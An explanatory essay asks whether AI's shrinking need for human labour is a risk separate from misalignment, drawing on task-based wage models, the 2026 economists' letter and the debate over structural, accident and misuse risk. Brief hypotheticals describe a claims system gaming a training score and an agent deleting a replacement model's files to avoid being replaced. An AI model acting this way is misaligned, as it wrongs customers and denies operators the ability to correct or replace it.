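# AI and the Declining Need for Human Labour: Is It a Separate Risk from Misalignment?

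## What the question asks

Artificial intelligence may reduce how much employers and governments need human labour, meaning how much worse off they would be without it. If that need falls far enough, people could lose wages, and with them some bargaining power and political influence. Most writing on AI safety is about a different danger, misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. People who study AI disagree about whether the declining need for labour is a separate risk or a form of misalignment.

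Suppose an insurance firm has forty claims handlers. Its managers buy an AI system and tell it to settle routine claims by the rules in the company handbook. The system pays valid claims, rejects bad ones, keeps a log that anyone in the firm can read, and stops when a manager tells it to. The managers fire nobody, but they no longer replace the eight or so handlers who retire or take other jobs each year. After three years, sixteen remain. The people who have lost most are the school leavers who would have applied for the jobs that the firm no longer advertised.

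This may not even be a harm, since insurance gets cheaper and the school leavers may find equally well-paid work. Any harm would come from most employers doing the same thing at about the same time. Some researchers would call that structural risk, meaning harm that arises because AI changes incentives or the balance of power, without a malfunction or a malicious user.

### Terms

An AI system is aligned when it pursues the goals its developers or users intend, and misaligned when it pursues others. The claims system stays aligned however many jobs disappear, because alignment concerns the system's relation to the people who direct it, not the firm's relation to everyone else. Writers sometimes call a whole economy "misaligned" when it serves its members badly, but they are criticising its institutions, and the criticism could be true even if no machine had the wrong goals.

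Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that act against their wishes. A system can be misaligned while humans still control it. If the claims system began to refuse valid claims because refusals raised a score its developers had used in training, it would be misaligned, but the managers could still switch it off.

Two economic statistics also matter, total wages and the labour share, and they can move in opposite directions. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work; the rest goes to the owners of things like buildings, machines and software. If a country's income grows from 100 to 150 while its total wages grow from 60 to 75, workers as a group earn a quarter more, but the labour share drops from 60% to 50%.

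The labour force participation rate is the share of adults who are working or looking for work. Suppose that out of 1,000 adults, 600 have jobs and 30 are looking for one. The participation rate is 63%. The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force that is looking for work, which here is 30 out of 630, or just under 5%. If all 30 stop looking, unemployment falls to zero and participation falls to 60%, though nobody has found a job. The insurance firm's school leavers could disappear from the unemployment figures in the same way.

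### Need and perceived need

The need for labour depends on what would happen if the workers were not there. Managers cannot observe this directly, so they hire based on the perceived need for labour, which is what they believe, rightly or wrongly, the need is or soon will be.

Radiology shows how the perceived need for human labour can collapse while the actual need does not. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, predicted the end of human radiologists within a few years. Instead, the economics writer Noah Smith recounts in Noahpinion's *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*, radiologists' hiring and salaries boomed because AI complemented their skills. Hinton was a forecaster, not an employer, and the boom suggests that hospitals did not act on his forecast. A hospital that had stopped training radiologists because of it would have ended up with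 too few.

The opposite gap arises when the need for human labour falls but the perceived need does not. Suppose the partners of an accounting office try an AI bookkeeper in 2023, see it garble the invoices, and stop using AI. By 2026 newer systems could do the job well, but the partners have not looked again and still replace every bookkeeper who leaves. The bookkeepers' jobs and wages depend on a mistaken belief, and they could be lost quickly once a partner sees a newer system working at a competitor's office.

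### What AI systems can do in December 2026

The question is pressing because AI can take over more than small pieces of work. As of December 2026, AI agents (models that carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor) often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its "50% time horizon" is the time people take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability (Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. The second estimate was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the tests contained few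 tasks that long. METR then added longer ones. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that by November leading models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

Employers expect much more of an employee than a 50% chance of success, though, and AI does best on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models, including the two at the top of its own capability index, on work from its own office. None met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

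OpenAI's experience of using AI in its own research is similarly mixed. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but added that people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Two months later, Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported the company's success rates: agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running trained models.

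The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks figures like these discredit the benchmark charts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. As Naam acknowledges, part of that gap reflects a difference in what counts as a task, since benchmark designers favour tidy problems with a mechanical test of success. The figures from internal work are surely the better guide to the need for labour, but the public knows less about them than about the benchmarks.

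### The letter "We Must Act Now"

On 13 July 2026, Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab released an open letter on AI and the economy. According to the lab's announcement, *We Must Act Now* (2026), more than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed the letter, including sixteen Nobel laureates. Two days later, nearly 2,000 people had signed. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) noted that the signatories ranged politically from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right.

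Four economists organised the statement: Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Tom Cunningham of METR. Korinek is on leave from Virginia and runs a research programme on the economics of transformative AI at Anthropic (Buie-Moltz, 2026, *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy*). Other signatories who work at AI companies include OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. Silicon Canals pointed out that they signed as individuals, so their signatures do not commit their employers to anything.

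The letter's signatories write that AI may become "radically more powerful" over the next ten years. They say this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. They name one risk, large-scale job displacement (machines taking over tasks that people used to do for pay), and also mention the prospect of major gains in living standards. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study these changes and to "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society".

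They do not mention loss of control, misalignment or extinction. An earlier and equally famous statement did not mention jobs. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a single sentence, which Time printed in full, ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Neither omission is strong evidence of what the signatories think. Axios observed that the organisers of the 2026 letter won broad agreement by keeping the text tight and vague, and anyone collecting signatures has reason to leave out whatever would put signers off.

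The letter is not a forecast either. It is worded with "may" and "could", so economists who disagree about AI's effect on jobs could all sign it. A month before the letter, the Wall Street Journal had asked 16 leading economists how AI would affect the number of jobs. Eight expected no net change, five expected net losses and three expected net growth, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

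In reply to the letter, John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing". Smith declined to sign, and argued that governments must act on AI as a severe security threat but that the right response to its economic effects may be to do nothing. Daron Acemoglu of MIT signed after helping to revise the wording. Acemoglu wrote that the industry's pursuit of artificial general intelligence is in all but name "an agenda for displacing humans from ...". On that view, displacement is close to being the purpose of the technology, and a perfectly obedient system would only bring it about more efficiently.

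### Four meanings of "separate"

Smith and Acemoglu both treat job loss as a subject of its own, but they have different things in mind. The word "separate" could describe either view, and it can mean at least four things.

"Separate" can refer to causes. Misalignment begins with a system whose goals nobody intended, whereas the events at the insurance firm began with managers getting what they asked for. Two risks have separate causes if each could run its course without the event that sets off the other. They might still share a more distant cause, such as the decision to build more capable systems.

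A legislator will probably care more about remedies, and Smith's distinction between security and economics is a claim about remedies. The question is then how much of the danger to workers would remain if engineers solved alignment, and how much of the danger of losing control would remain if a government guaranteed every citizen a decent income. If neither remedy would reduce the other danger, each problem needs its own budget and experts. The remedies could also partly overlap, because some measures, such as releasing new models more slowly, might reduce both dangers.

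The two risks could also differ in their outcomes. High unemployment in a country with working courts and elections is plainly different from people being unable to shut down machines that act against them. The difference is less clear in the bleaker accounts of job loss. Under the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation. People living at the end of that process might find it hard to tell whether misalignment or the declining need for their labour had caused it.

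The last meaning is statistical independence. Events A and B are independent when P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). In other words, learning that A has happened does not change the probability of B.

A made-up example shows how easily independence can fail. Suppose there is a 50% chance that very capable AI arrives by a certain date, and that neither mass displacement nor loss of control can happen without it. If it does arrive, displacement has a probability of 80% and loss of control 20%, and neither affects the probability of the other. Overall, displacement has a probability of 40% and loss of control 10%. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 4%, but it is actually 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 8%. Anyone who learned that mass displacement had happened should double their estimate for loss of control, from 10% to 20%, because they would then know that very capable AI had arrived. Under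 other assumptions, the two events would tend to exclude each other, for example if loss of control came early and wrecked the ordinary economy before employers could displace anyone.

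## Accident, misuse and structural risk

Whether job loss and misalignment have separate causes depends partly on how one classifies causes. By 2019 most people who wrote about AI risk used two categories: misuse, in which somebody used AI to do harm, and accidents, in which AI systems behaved in harmful ways nobody intended. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda, counted cases in which designers give a system the wrong objective as accidents, so most of what researchers now call misalignment would have belonged in that category. The insurance firm whose claims system followed its instructions and gradually replaced the claims staff fits neither category.

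### Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that people who think in terms of accident and misuse tend to look only at the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Such people then propose remedies for that step, such as ethical guidelines for engineers or punishment for culprits. But the chain is often much longer, with better places to break it.

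Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the railways of 1914. On one prominent account, the railways helped to cause the First World War because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise either quickly and completely or not at all. This gave a government that merely feared an attack a reason to mobilise first. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge, but the example shows how a technology could do great harm even when it works as designed and nobody misuses it.

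They proposed adding a structural perspective, which means asking how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. For example, one might ask whether a new system makes defensive moves harder to tell from attacks, or makes a market look like a race only one firm can win.

One can imagine preventing misuse by giving a user better motives or less access, and preventing an accident by making an engineer more patient or competent. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe think that in many situations changing any one person would leave the risk about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

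### Causes in both directions

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's best-developed example of AI changing a structure is nuclear deterrence. A nuclear state deters attack by keeping some weapons where they would survive a first strike, for instance on submarines that an enemy cannot find. If AI made those submarines much easier to track, their owner might fear losing them in a surprise attack and would be under pressure to escalate early in a crisis. A resulting war might not involve any AI systems, but AI would still have made it more likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains to be seen how plausible this is.

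Cyber conflict works similarly. States already feel pressure to break into each other's networks before a crisis begins, even for defensive reasons, and the target cannot easily tell a precaution from the start of an attack. Many analysts worry that AI will help attackers more than defenders, which would increase that pressure.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe also mention labour displacement, in a single clause: AI could make it "increasingly attractive to substitute capital for labor". They list it with monopolies and the erosion of privacy among the harms that AI could cause without any accident or obvious misuse.

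Social structure also affects how people build and use AI. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. Commentators had first blamed the car's vision system. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have worked under the same pressures.

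Armies face a version of this, but no regulator oversees them. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, said the United States would probably pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from machines' speed.

AI makes it cheaper for an employer to do without a clerk, and the prospect of saving clerks' wages gives investors a reason to fund more capable AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-wrote, points out that pay for labour makes up more than half of the world's economic output. The paper gives this as a reason to expect developers to keep spending enormous sums on larger models.

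### A test and four cases

The division can serve as a test of what caused a harm. If making the system work as its developers and users intended would have prevented the harm, it was an accident. If removing every user's intent to do harm would have prevented it, it was misuse. If neither change would have prevented it, the cause was structural.

Suppose an AI agent runs a shipping company's computers, and when an operator begins to install a newer model, the agent deletes that model's files. This is an accident, because nobody meant harm and an agent that worked as intended would have done none. "Accident" is an odd word for sabotage, and Shah and colleagues use two narrower terms. They call it misalignment when a system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, and a mistake when the system does not know that it is causing harm. They use "know" very broadly, to cover any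 harm whose cause lies in the system or its training. An assistant that jokes about death to a user at a funeral makes a mistake if nobody has told it about the funeral.

Mass replacement of workers by obedient systems is a structural risk rather than an accident or misuse. Suppose that over ten years a country's employers replace most of their office staff, wages fall, and the people who lost their jobs find nothing comparable. The systems did what managers asked, so better-behaved systems would not have helped. Kinder intentions would not have helped much either, since the managers wanted lower costs and bore no one ill will.

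The declining need for human labour also meets a stricter definition from Shah and colleagues, who count a harm as structural only if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it. If a single insurer had kept its claims handlers, national employment would have been much the same.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents an economic model in which employers keep replacing workers even though they foresee the result. This happens because workers are also customers. In an invented example, a town has ten firms, whose workers buy everything from those firms. Replacing one worker saves a firm $10,000 a year, but the worker then spends less, which costs each of the ten firms $2,000 in lost profit. The firm that replaced the worker is still $8,000 better off. If all ten firms replace a worker, each saves $10,000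 but loses $20,000, which is $2,000 for each worker replaced. A manager who understands this still gains by replacing a worker, whatever the other nine firms do.

In the model, more competition and better AI both make the problem worse. A tax on automation removes it, but universal basic income and retraining do not. The model applies only if AI displaces workers faster than the economy can find them other work, and economists disagree about whether it will.

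A ruler's use of AI to crush a strike is harder to classify. Suppose dockworkers walk out, and the ruler uses one AI system to identify the organisers from phone records and others to run the cranes until the strike collapses. The systems all work as intended, and a ruler who meant no harm would not have used them this way, so this is misuse. But AI has also changed the ruler's position. Without it, the same ruler would have needed police officers willing to hunt for the organisers and people able to work the cranes, and might have negotiated instead. Later rulers will have the same systems, and rulers who no longer need their people may be dangerous even if they are not unusually cruel.

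The strike also fits none of the categories in the DeepMind paper. Shah and colleagues define misuse as harm that a user causes against the developer's intent. If the ruler's own ministry developed the systems, the user and developer wanted the same thing, so the strike was not misuse. It was not misalignment or a mistake, since the systems did what everyone in charge wanted. It was not structural either, since one person could have prevented it by behaving differently. Shah and colleagues chose their four areas to group risks with similar remedies. They say that the areas overlap and leave gaps, but this gap is a large one for anyone worried about governments.

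The fourth case is a firm that cuts safety checks to keep up with its rivals. Suppose it sells a model that recommends drug doses, and halves the testing time because a competitor is about to release a similar model. The firm's model has a fault that longer tests would have caught, and patients die. The deaths were an accident, because a model that worked as intended would have harmed nobody. Yet the firm would probably have finished the tests without a rival.

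There is some evidence that competition encourages less safe AI development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a developer who delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. It also finds little evidence on whether developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long run. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people competed in pairs, and falling behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected risk scores from 272 experts, who could revise them after reading each other's comments. One expert changed their scores after reflecting that quite severe harms could be traced back to competition, through "corner-cutting on safety" and pressure to deploy.

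Competition does not always make products less safe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that legal liability and the commercial value of reliable systems can change the outcome. A hospital, for example, has good reasons to pay more for a model that does not harm its patients. The paper also argues that competition often works through other mechanisms and seldom starts a disaster by itself. That fits the drug-dosing case, in which competition led to deaths only by producing a faulty model.

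So the test has the weakness that Zwetsloot and Dafoe criticized, because it too covers only the last step before a harm. It can identify a harm that needs neither a malfunction nor a malicious user, such as mass replacement, but it cannot show that an accident or a misuse had no structural cause. Showing that requires asking whether another person in the same position would probably have done the same thing.

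### Is a known side effect an accident?

*Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a January 2023 blog post by the AI researcher David Krueger, criticised the two older categories. Krueger (2023) wrote that the large majority of existential risk from AI ("x-risk", the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad) is structural, "like climate change". Krueger expected companies to deploy AI recklessly and let others bear the consequences, and argued that calling the result an accident would excuse people who should have known better, while calling it misuse would suggest that they had set out to destroy the world, which almost nobody wants. In Krueger's view, most people are "somewhat selfish" and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit.

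Rohin Shah, later the lead author of the DeepMind paper, thought "structural" sounded more like an excuse than "accident" did, because it suggests that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. People call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners accidents and still blame Boeing. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers need only be more careful, when their incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful.

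Another researcher, Steven Byrnes, defended the distinction on practical grounds. He argued that newcomers often assume people who fear AI catastrophe are thinking of villains, so it helps to have a word for cases where an AI kills everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on. Krueger replied, "A known side-effect is not an accident." Byrnes pointed out that everyone calls Three Mile Island, at the American nuclear plant, an accident, even though the official commission assigned plenty of blame for it. But he eventually agreed that accident and misuse do not cover everything, since two countries might each use an obedient AI to try to win a war and together wipe out humanity.

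Much of this disagreement is about the connotations of one word, as Byrnes suspected. The remark about side effects still matters for job loss. A manager who replaces forty claims handlers knows they will lose their jobs, so the loss is hardly an accident. It isn't misuse either, because unemployment was never the manager's aim.

Lawyers make finer distinctions. A commenter on another forum post about structural risk listed them: intent, oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of a side effect), negligence (a chance the person should have known about) and accident (a chance nobody could have expected the person to know about). On that scale, the manager has oblique intent towards the forty jobs, but is perhaps reckless, or not even that, towards wages across the country, since one firm's decision barely affects them.

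*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) similarly sorts large-scale harms from AI by who is accountable. One branch of its decision tree, "willful indifference", covers widespread harm that an AI system's creators expect and allow as a side effect of seeking profit or influence. Another, "diffusion of responsibility", covers harm from technology for which no single group is accountable. The firm that cut its safety checks might belong on the first branch, if its managers knew how dangerous the model was. Mass replacement belongs on the second. The strike belongs on a separate branch, "state weaponization", if the ruler's ministry built the systems.

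### Does "structural" take in everything?

Disasters seldom have one cause. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) find common organisational causes behind the Challenger space shuttle explosion, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX crashes. They argue that the companies building AI now face the same dynamics, however capable their systems become. So the 737 MAX, which Shah used as a plain example of an accident, is also an example of an organisation drifting towards failure.

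But if incentives lie behind almost every disaster, almost every risk is structural, and the word no longer helps anyone decide what to work on. Sam Clarke, with Jess Whittlestone, had tried to address this problem a year before Krueger's post in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, the forum post that drew the comment about law. They argued that structure is first of all a perspective one can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, but one can still ask how much changing incentives would reduce a particular risk, compared with other measures.

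Clarke and Whittlestone allowed for two kinds of risk that the structural perspective highlights, though they warned that both overlap with accident and misuse. The first is AI risks with structural causes, such as the Uber crash, or a future in which competent, well-meaning people hand more and more control to AI to avoid falling behind. The second is risks that do not look like AI risks but that AI makes worse, such as nuclear war. Job loss could belong to either. Replacing staff to keep up with competitors resembles handing over control, while a riot among the unemployed would be a long-standing kind of harm with AI as a new cause.

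Clarke later found even this too elaborate. In a comment below the post, Clarke wrote that things go wrong through "malintent, incompetence, or the incentives", often in a complicated mixture of all three, and that naming a risk after whichever cause is "mostly" responsible only adds confusion. This is probably the most sensible position in the debate, though accepting it means doing without a category.

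*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024), by Kyle Kilian of the Transformative Futures Institute, defines structural risks as the dynamics that arise when people develop and deploy advanced AI within a wider social and technical system, including chains of events, incentives and imbalances of power. Kilian divides these risks into three categories according to what starts them. Some start with a social structure. For example, software developers' habit of publishing their work openly could spread an unsafe model. Others start with an AI system, such as the recommendation algorithms on social media that may have made politics more polarised. The third category covers feedback loops, such as a race in which companies hurry to keep up with each other while governments, afraid of foreign rivals, pay them to hurry more.

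Kilian admits that sorting risks by what came first is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem", and job loss shows why. It can be said to start with the system, because AI makes clerks replaceable, or with the structure, because competition makes firms replace them. It can also be described as a feedback loop, because the savings pay for better AI. All three descriptions are correct. The definition is also so broad that Kilian groups accidents, misuse and structural risks together, which supports the concern that "structural" covers everything.

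Kilian's proposal for measurement, an index modelled on the ones banks and governments use for political risk, is more promising. It would track how fast AI spreads, how deeply companies and armies integrate it, how well policy keeps up, and how dependent people and organisations become. The measure of dependence would cover businesses' need for human labour. If demand for workers fell while automation rose steeply, Kilian would read that as a sign that society was coming to depend on AI and moving away from human labour. Some of the scores would rest on experts' judgement, as Kilian says, but the index could at least show whether the need for labour was falling, even if people disagreed about what kind of risk that was.

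### What the label settles about job loss

If obedient systems and well-meaning managers can produce job loss, the risk is structural, and better engineering and better managers will not be enough to prevent it. Any remedy has to change what many employers do at once. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that such coordinated change is often the most effective policy against a structural risk and sometimes the only one. They take some hope from the Montreal Protocol, under which countries agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The automation tax in Falk and Tsoukalas's model would work similarly, since every firm would have to pay it.

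The label also affects who works on the problem. The international AI safety report lists labour market risks under "systemic risks", separately from malicious use and malfunctions, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary, *International AI safety report 2026*. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their technical plan because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, which an AI developer can do little to create. That is reasonable as long as someone else works on those risks. Shah and colleagues add that better alignment techniques would make solutions easier to carry out, for instance by letting regulators require models to follow loosely worded rules.

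The label does not establish whether mass job loss will happen or whether it would be harmful. In a story Critch and Russell use to illustrate diffusion of responsibility, firms automate almost every job, most of the workers leave with generous severance pay, and the average quality of life rises in nearly every country. The harm comes later, after the automated companies have come to trade so much with one another that they no longer need human customers or staff and people can no longer stop them. The companies then use up the farmland and drinking water that people depend on.

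By that point the companies are pursuing goals "misaligned with preserving our long-term well-being", although no machine in the story disobeys its owner. Shah and colleagues likewise list something close to gradual disempowerment among structural risks. Job loss and misalignment may also rise together, because the competition that leads a developer to skip safety tests can lead its customers to replace their staff sooner.

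## How automation lowers the demand for human work

Machines have been taking over people's work for more than two centuries, yet average wages have risen and mass unemployment has never become permanent. According to Barnett's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), most economists infer from this that automation creates at least as many opportunities as it destroys. Barnett thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do every kind of work people do, might break the pattern. Whether AGI would do so depends on why wages rose.

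### A job as a bundle of tasks

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo give an influential account in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), which treats production as a set of tasks, each of which either people or machines could do. Making a shirt, for example, involves designing it, spinning the yarn, weaving the cloth, dyeing it, keeping the accounts and selling the result. Automation means that a machine becomes able to do a task that only people could do before, and does it cheaply enough that firms switch to the machine.

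A claims handler's job is a bundle of tasks. The handler reads forms, checks them against the policy, phones claimants, inspects damaged roofs and decides which stories sound false. If an AI system takes over the reading and checking, each claim needs fewer hours of human work, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect. But claims then cost less to settle, so the insurer can cut its prices and sell more policies, which means more claimants to phone and more roofs to inspect. This is the productivity effect. It also raises demand at other firms, because customers who save on insurance spend the money on other things.

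The insurer may also need people to audit the system's decisions and hear appeals, which no one did before. New tasks like these have been an important source of jobs. In the nineteenth century they included the work of machinists, conductors and managers, and more recently they have included programming and computer security. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that about half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2015 took place in occupations whose job titles or tasks changed.

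*The Last Ten Per Cent*, from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American think tank, points out that when some of a job's tasks are automated, the remaining tasks may expand, or the job may change character entirely. Claims handlers who no longer read forms might spend twice as long on the phone with people whose houses have burned down. Assuming that a job shrinks to whatever tasks remain is therefore an easy way to misuse the model.

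Automation raises output but lowers labour's share of it, so workers as a group gain only if output grows enough to make up for the smaller share. If the share falls from 60% to 55%, output has to rise by more than 9% before they gain anything.

Acemoglu and Restrepo worry most about mediocre machines that are only slightly cheaper than the people they replace. Those people lose the task, and the economy gains too little to create much demand for them elsewhere. A phone menu that replaces a receptionist and annoys callers is a likely example.

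### When wages fall

Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, derive the exact condition for one group of workers. In the simplest version, where workers cannot take up other groups' tasks, it is:

change in wage = (growth in output − share of the group's tasks lost to machines) ÷ λ

Here λ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. The group's wage falls if the percentage of its tasks it loses is larger than the percentage growth in output.

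In an invented example, λ is 0.5 and machines take over 10% of clerks' tasks. Clerks' wages fall by 10% if output grows by 5%, but rise by 4% if output grows by 12%. Workers who lost no tasks gain in both cases. In a real economy, some clerks would apply for other kinds of jobs, which would spread part of the loss to workers whose own tasks no machine can do.

The average wage always rises in this model, but that result depends on three assumptions: firms can buy as many machines as they like without driving up the price, markets are competitive, and doubling every input doubles output. The assumption about machines matters most for AI, because computing chips are scarce.

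American data from 1980 to 2016 support the mechanism. Acemoglu and colleagues compared 500 groups of workers and found that when a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by 12% relative to other groups and its members worked 8.2% fewer hours. When new tasks added 10% to a group's work, its relative wages rose by 8.5% and its hours by 26%. The data end before today's AI, and because the study compares groups with one another, it cannot establish whether workers as a whole gained.

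The letter "We Must Act Now", which Acemoglu signed, called for AI that "complements humans". That advice is hard to follow because, in the task model, a tool that helps people with their existing tasks can still lower their wages. For example, if a tool lets each claims handler settle twice as many claims, but people do not have many more accidents, the insurer needs fewer handlers. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore object to "augmenting technology" as a catchphrase. New tasks for people, by contrast, always raise wages in this model.

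### If AI can do all the work that growth depends on

New tasks have protected workers because people were better at them than machines. An AI that could learn each new task as soon as it appeared would remove that protection. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models what would follow, assuming that some finite amount of computing can do any kind of work without human guidance and that the supply of computing grows without limit.

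Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. For the economy to keep growing, either the amount of bottleneck work must grow or its price must rise without limit. Likely examples are producing energy, feeding people, delivering goods and advancing science. Supplementary work, such as hospitality, crafts, customer support and, Restrepo suspects, academic economics, can stay at the same level while everything else grows.

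In the model, firms eventually automate all bottleneck work. If repairing power lines required people, for example, a growing economy would need more and more repairs from the same number of people, so the price of a repair would keep rising. It would eventually exceed the finite cost of the computing and machinery needed to automate the job.

From then on, people and computing simply add to each other. In the simple case where all work is a bottleneck, Restrepo's equation amounts to:

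Y = A × (Q + H)

Y is output, Q is the supply of computing, H is the amount of computing needed to do everything workers do, and A is the output from one unit of computing. In today's economy a new machine often makes the worker beside it more valuable, but in this equation increasing Q does not change how much H adds to output.

The labour share then falls towards zero even if nobody's wage falls. If A is 1, H is 60 and there are 40 units of computing, output is 100, wages are 60 and the labour share is 60%. With 540 units, output is 600, wages are still 60 and the share is 10%. With 5,940 units, the share is 1%.

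The paper's title comes from comparing how much output each economy would lose if every worker stayed at home. Output would fall from 100 to 40 in the first economy and from 6,000 to 5,940 in the last. The absolute loss is 60 in both, so the need for labour is unchanged by that measure, but the relative loss shrinks from 60%, which is an economic collapse, to 1%, which is a bad year. All the AI systems in the model do the work their owners want, so people could become this unimportant without any misalignment.

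Automation might take a long time to lower the demand for human work. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. On those figures, the world's eight billion brains together have at least 80,000 times the capacity of its computers. Restrepo also cites an estimate that computing capacity could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations per second, which would make the brains' combined capacity negligible by comparison.

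#### Wages as distinct from the labour share

Restrepo also proves that total wages after AGI would be at least as high as before it. In his proof, a small group of workers stays in a zone without AI and produces and earns as much as it did before AGI. If workers outside the zone earned less, moving some of them in would raise the economy's output. A competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so workers outside must earn at least the old wage.

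This argument fails if anything besides computing and people is scarce. Restrepo acknowledges that a zone that needs land and electricity has to compete with data centres for them, though he expects AGI to expand the supply of both. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) also question his baseline in *Discussion*, a reply to the paper. Restrepo compares AGI with an economy that has no computing at all, but today's economy is already partly automated, and Thompson and colleagues think it is unclear whether workers would be better off than they are now.

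The proof also doesn't show that any particular worker's wage won't fall. An actuary earns a high wage today because few people can do the work and machines can't yet do all of it. Once AI can do all of an actuary's tasks, that wage premium disappears, even if total wages rise.

### The wage ceiling

In Restrepo's model, a wage can't exceed the cost of the computing that could do the same work. If an insurer can rent computing for $3 a unit, and four units do what a claims handler does in an hour, the insurer will pay a handler at most $12 an hour. A handler who used to earn $25 an hour has to accept $12 or find work that takes more computing to replace.

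If new chip factories lower the price of computing to 50 cents a unit, the ceiling on the hourly wage falls to $2. If programmers then find a way to do the job with one unit instead of four, the ceiling falls to 50 cents. This may be less terrible than it sounds, because cheap computing would also make many goods cheaper. But it would not create more land, and a person earning 50 cents an hour would still have to pay for housing. Barnett argues that AGI could push wages below what a person needs to survive.

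Computing might instead stay scarce because it has other valuable uses. If drug companies searching for new medicines bid the price up to $10 a unit, replacing the handler with AI costs $40 an hour. The insurer will then hire people at any wage up to $40, even though the AI settles claims as well as before.

The cost of computing limits how high the wage can go, but it doesn't stop the wage from falling. If thousands of former clerks apply for the job, the insurer may fill it for $9, even if computing would cost more. Low pay is also why people still do some supplementary work in Restrepo's model: so many are available to do it that replacing them isn't worth the computing.

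According to Fortune (2026), Restrepo's paper argues that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough. The paper presents this more cautiously, as an "intriguing possibility" about "much of today's work". It adds that supplementary work would not bring rising wages.

### Comparative advantage

The handler on $40 an hour illustrates comparative advantage, the principle economists most often cite against fears of mass joblessness. AI may be better than people at everything, but computing power used to settle claims cannot search for medicines at the same time. People give up less by settling claims, so it makes sense to leave that work to them. Smith (2024) used the principle in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* to argue that people might keep good jobs however capable AI became. Reposting the piece two years later, Smith objected that most people had taken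 this as a promise, when the claim was only that such a future was possible.

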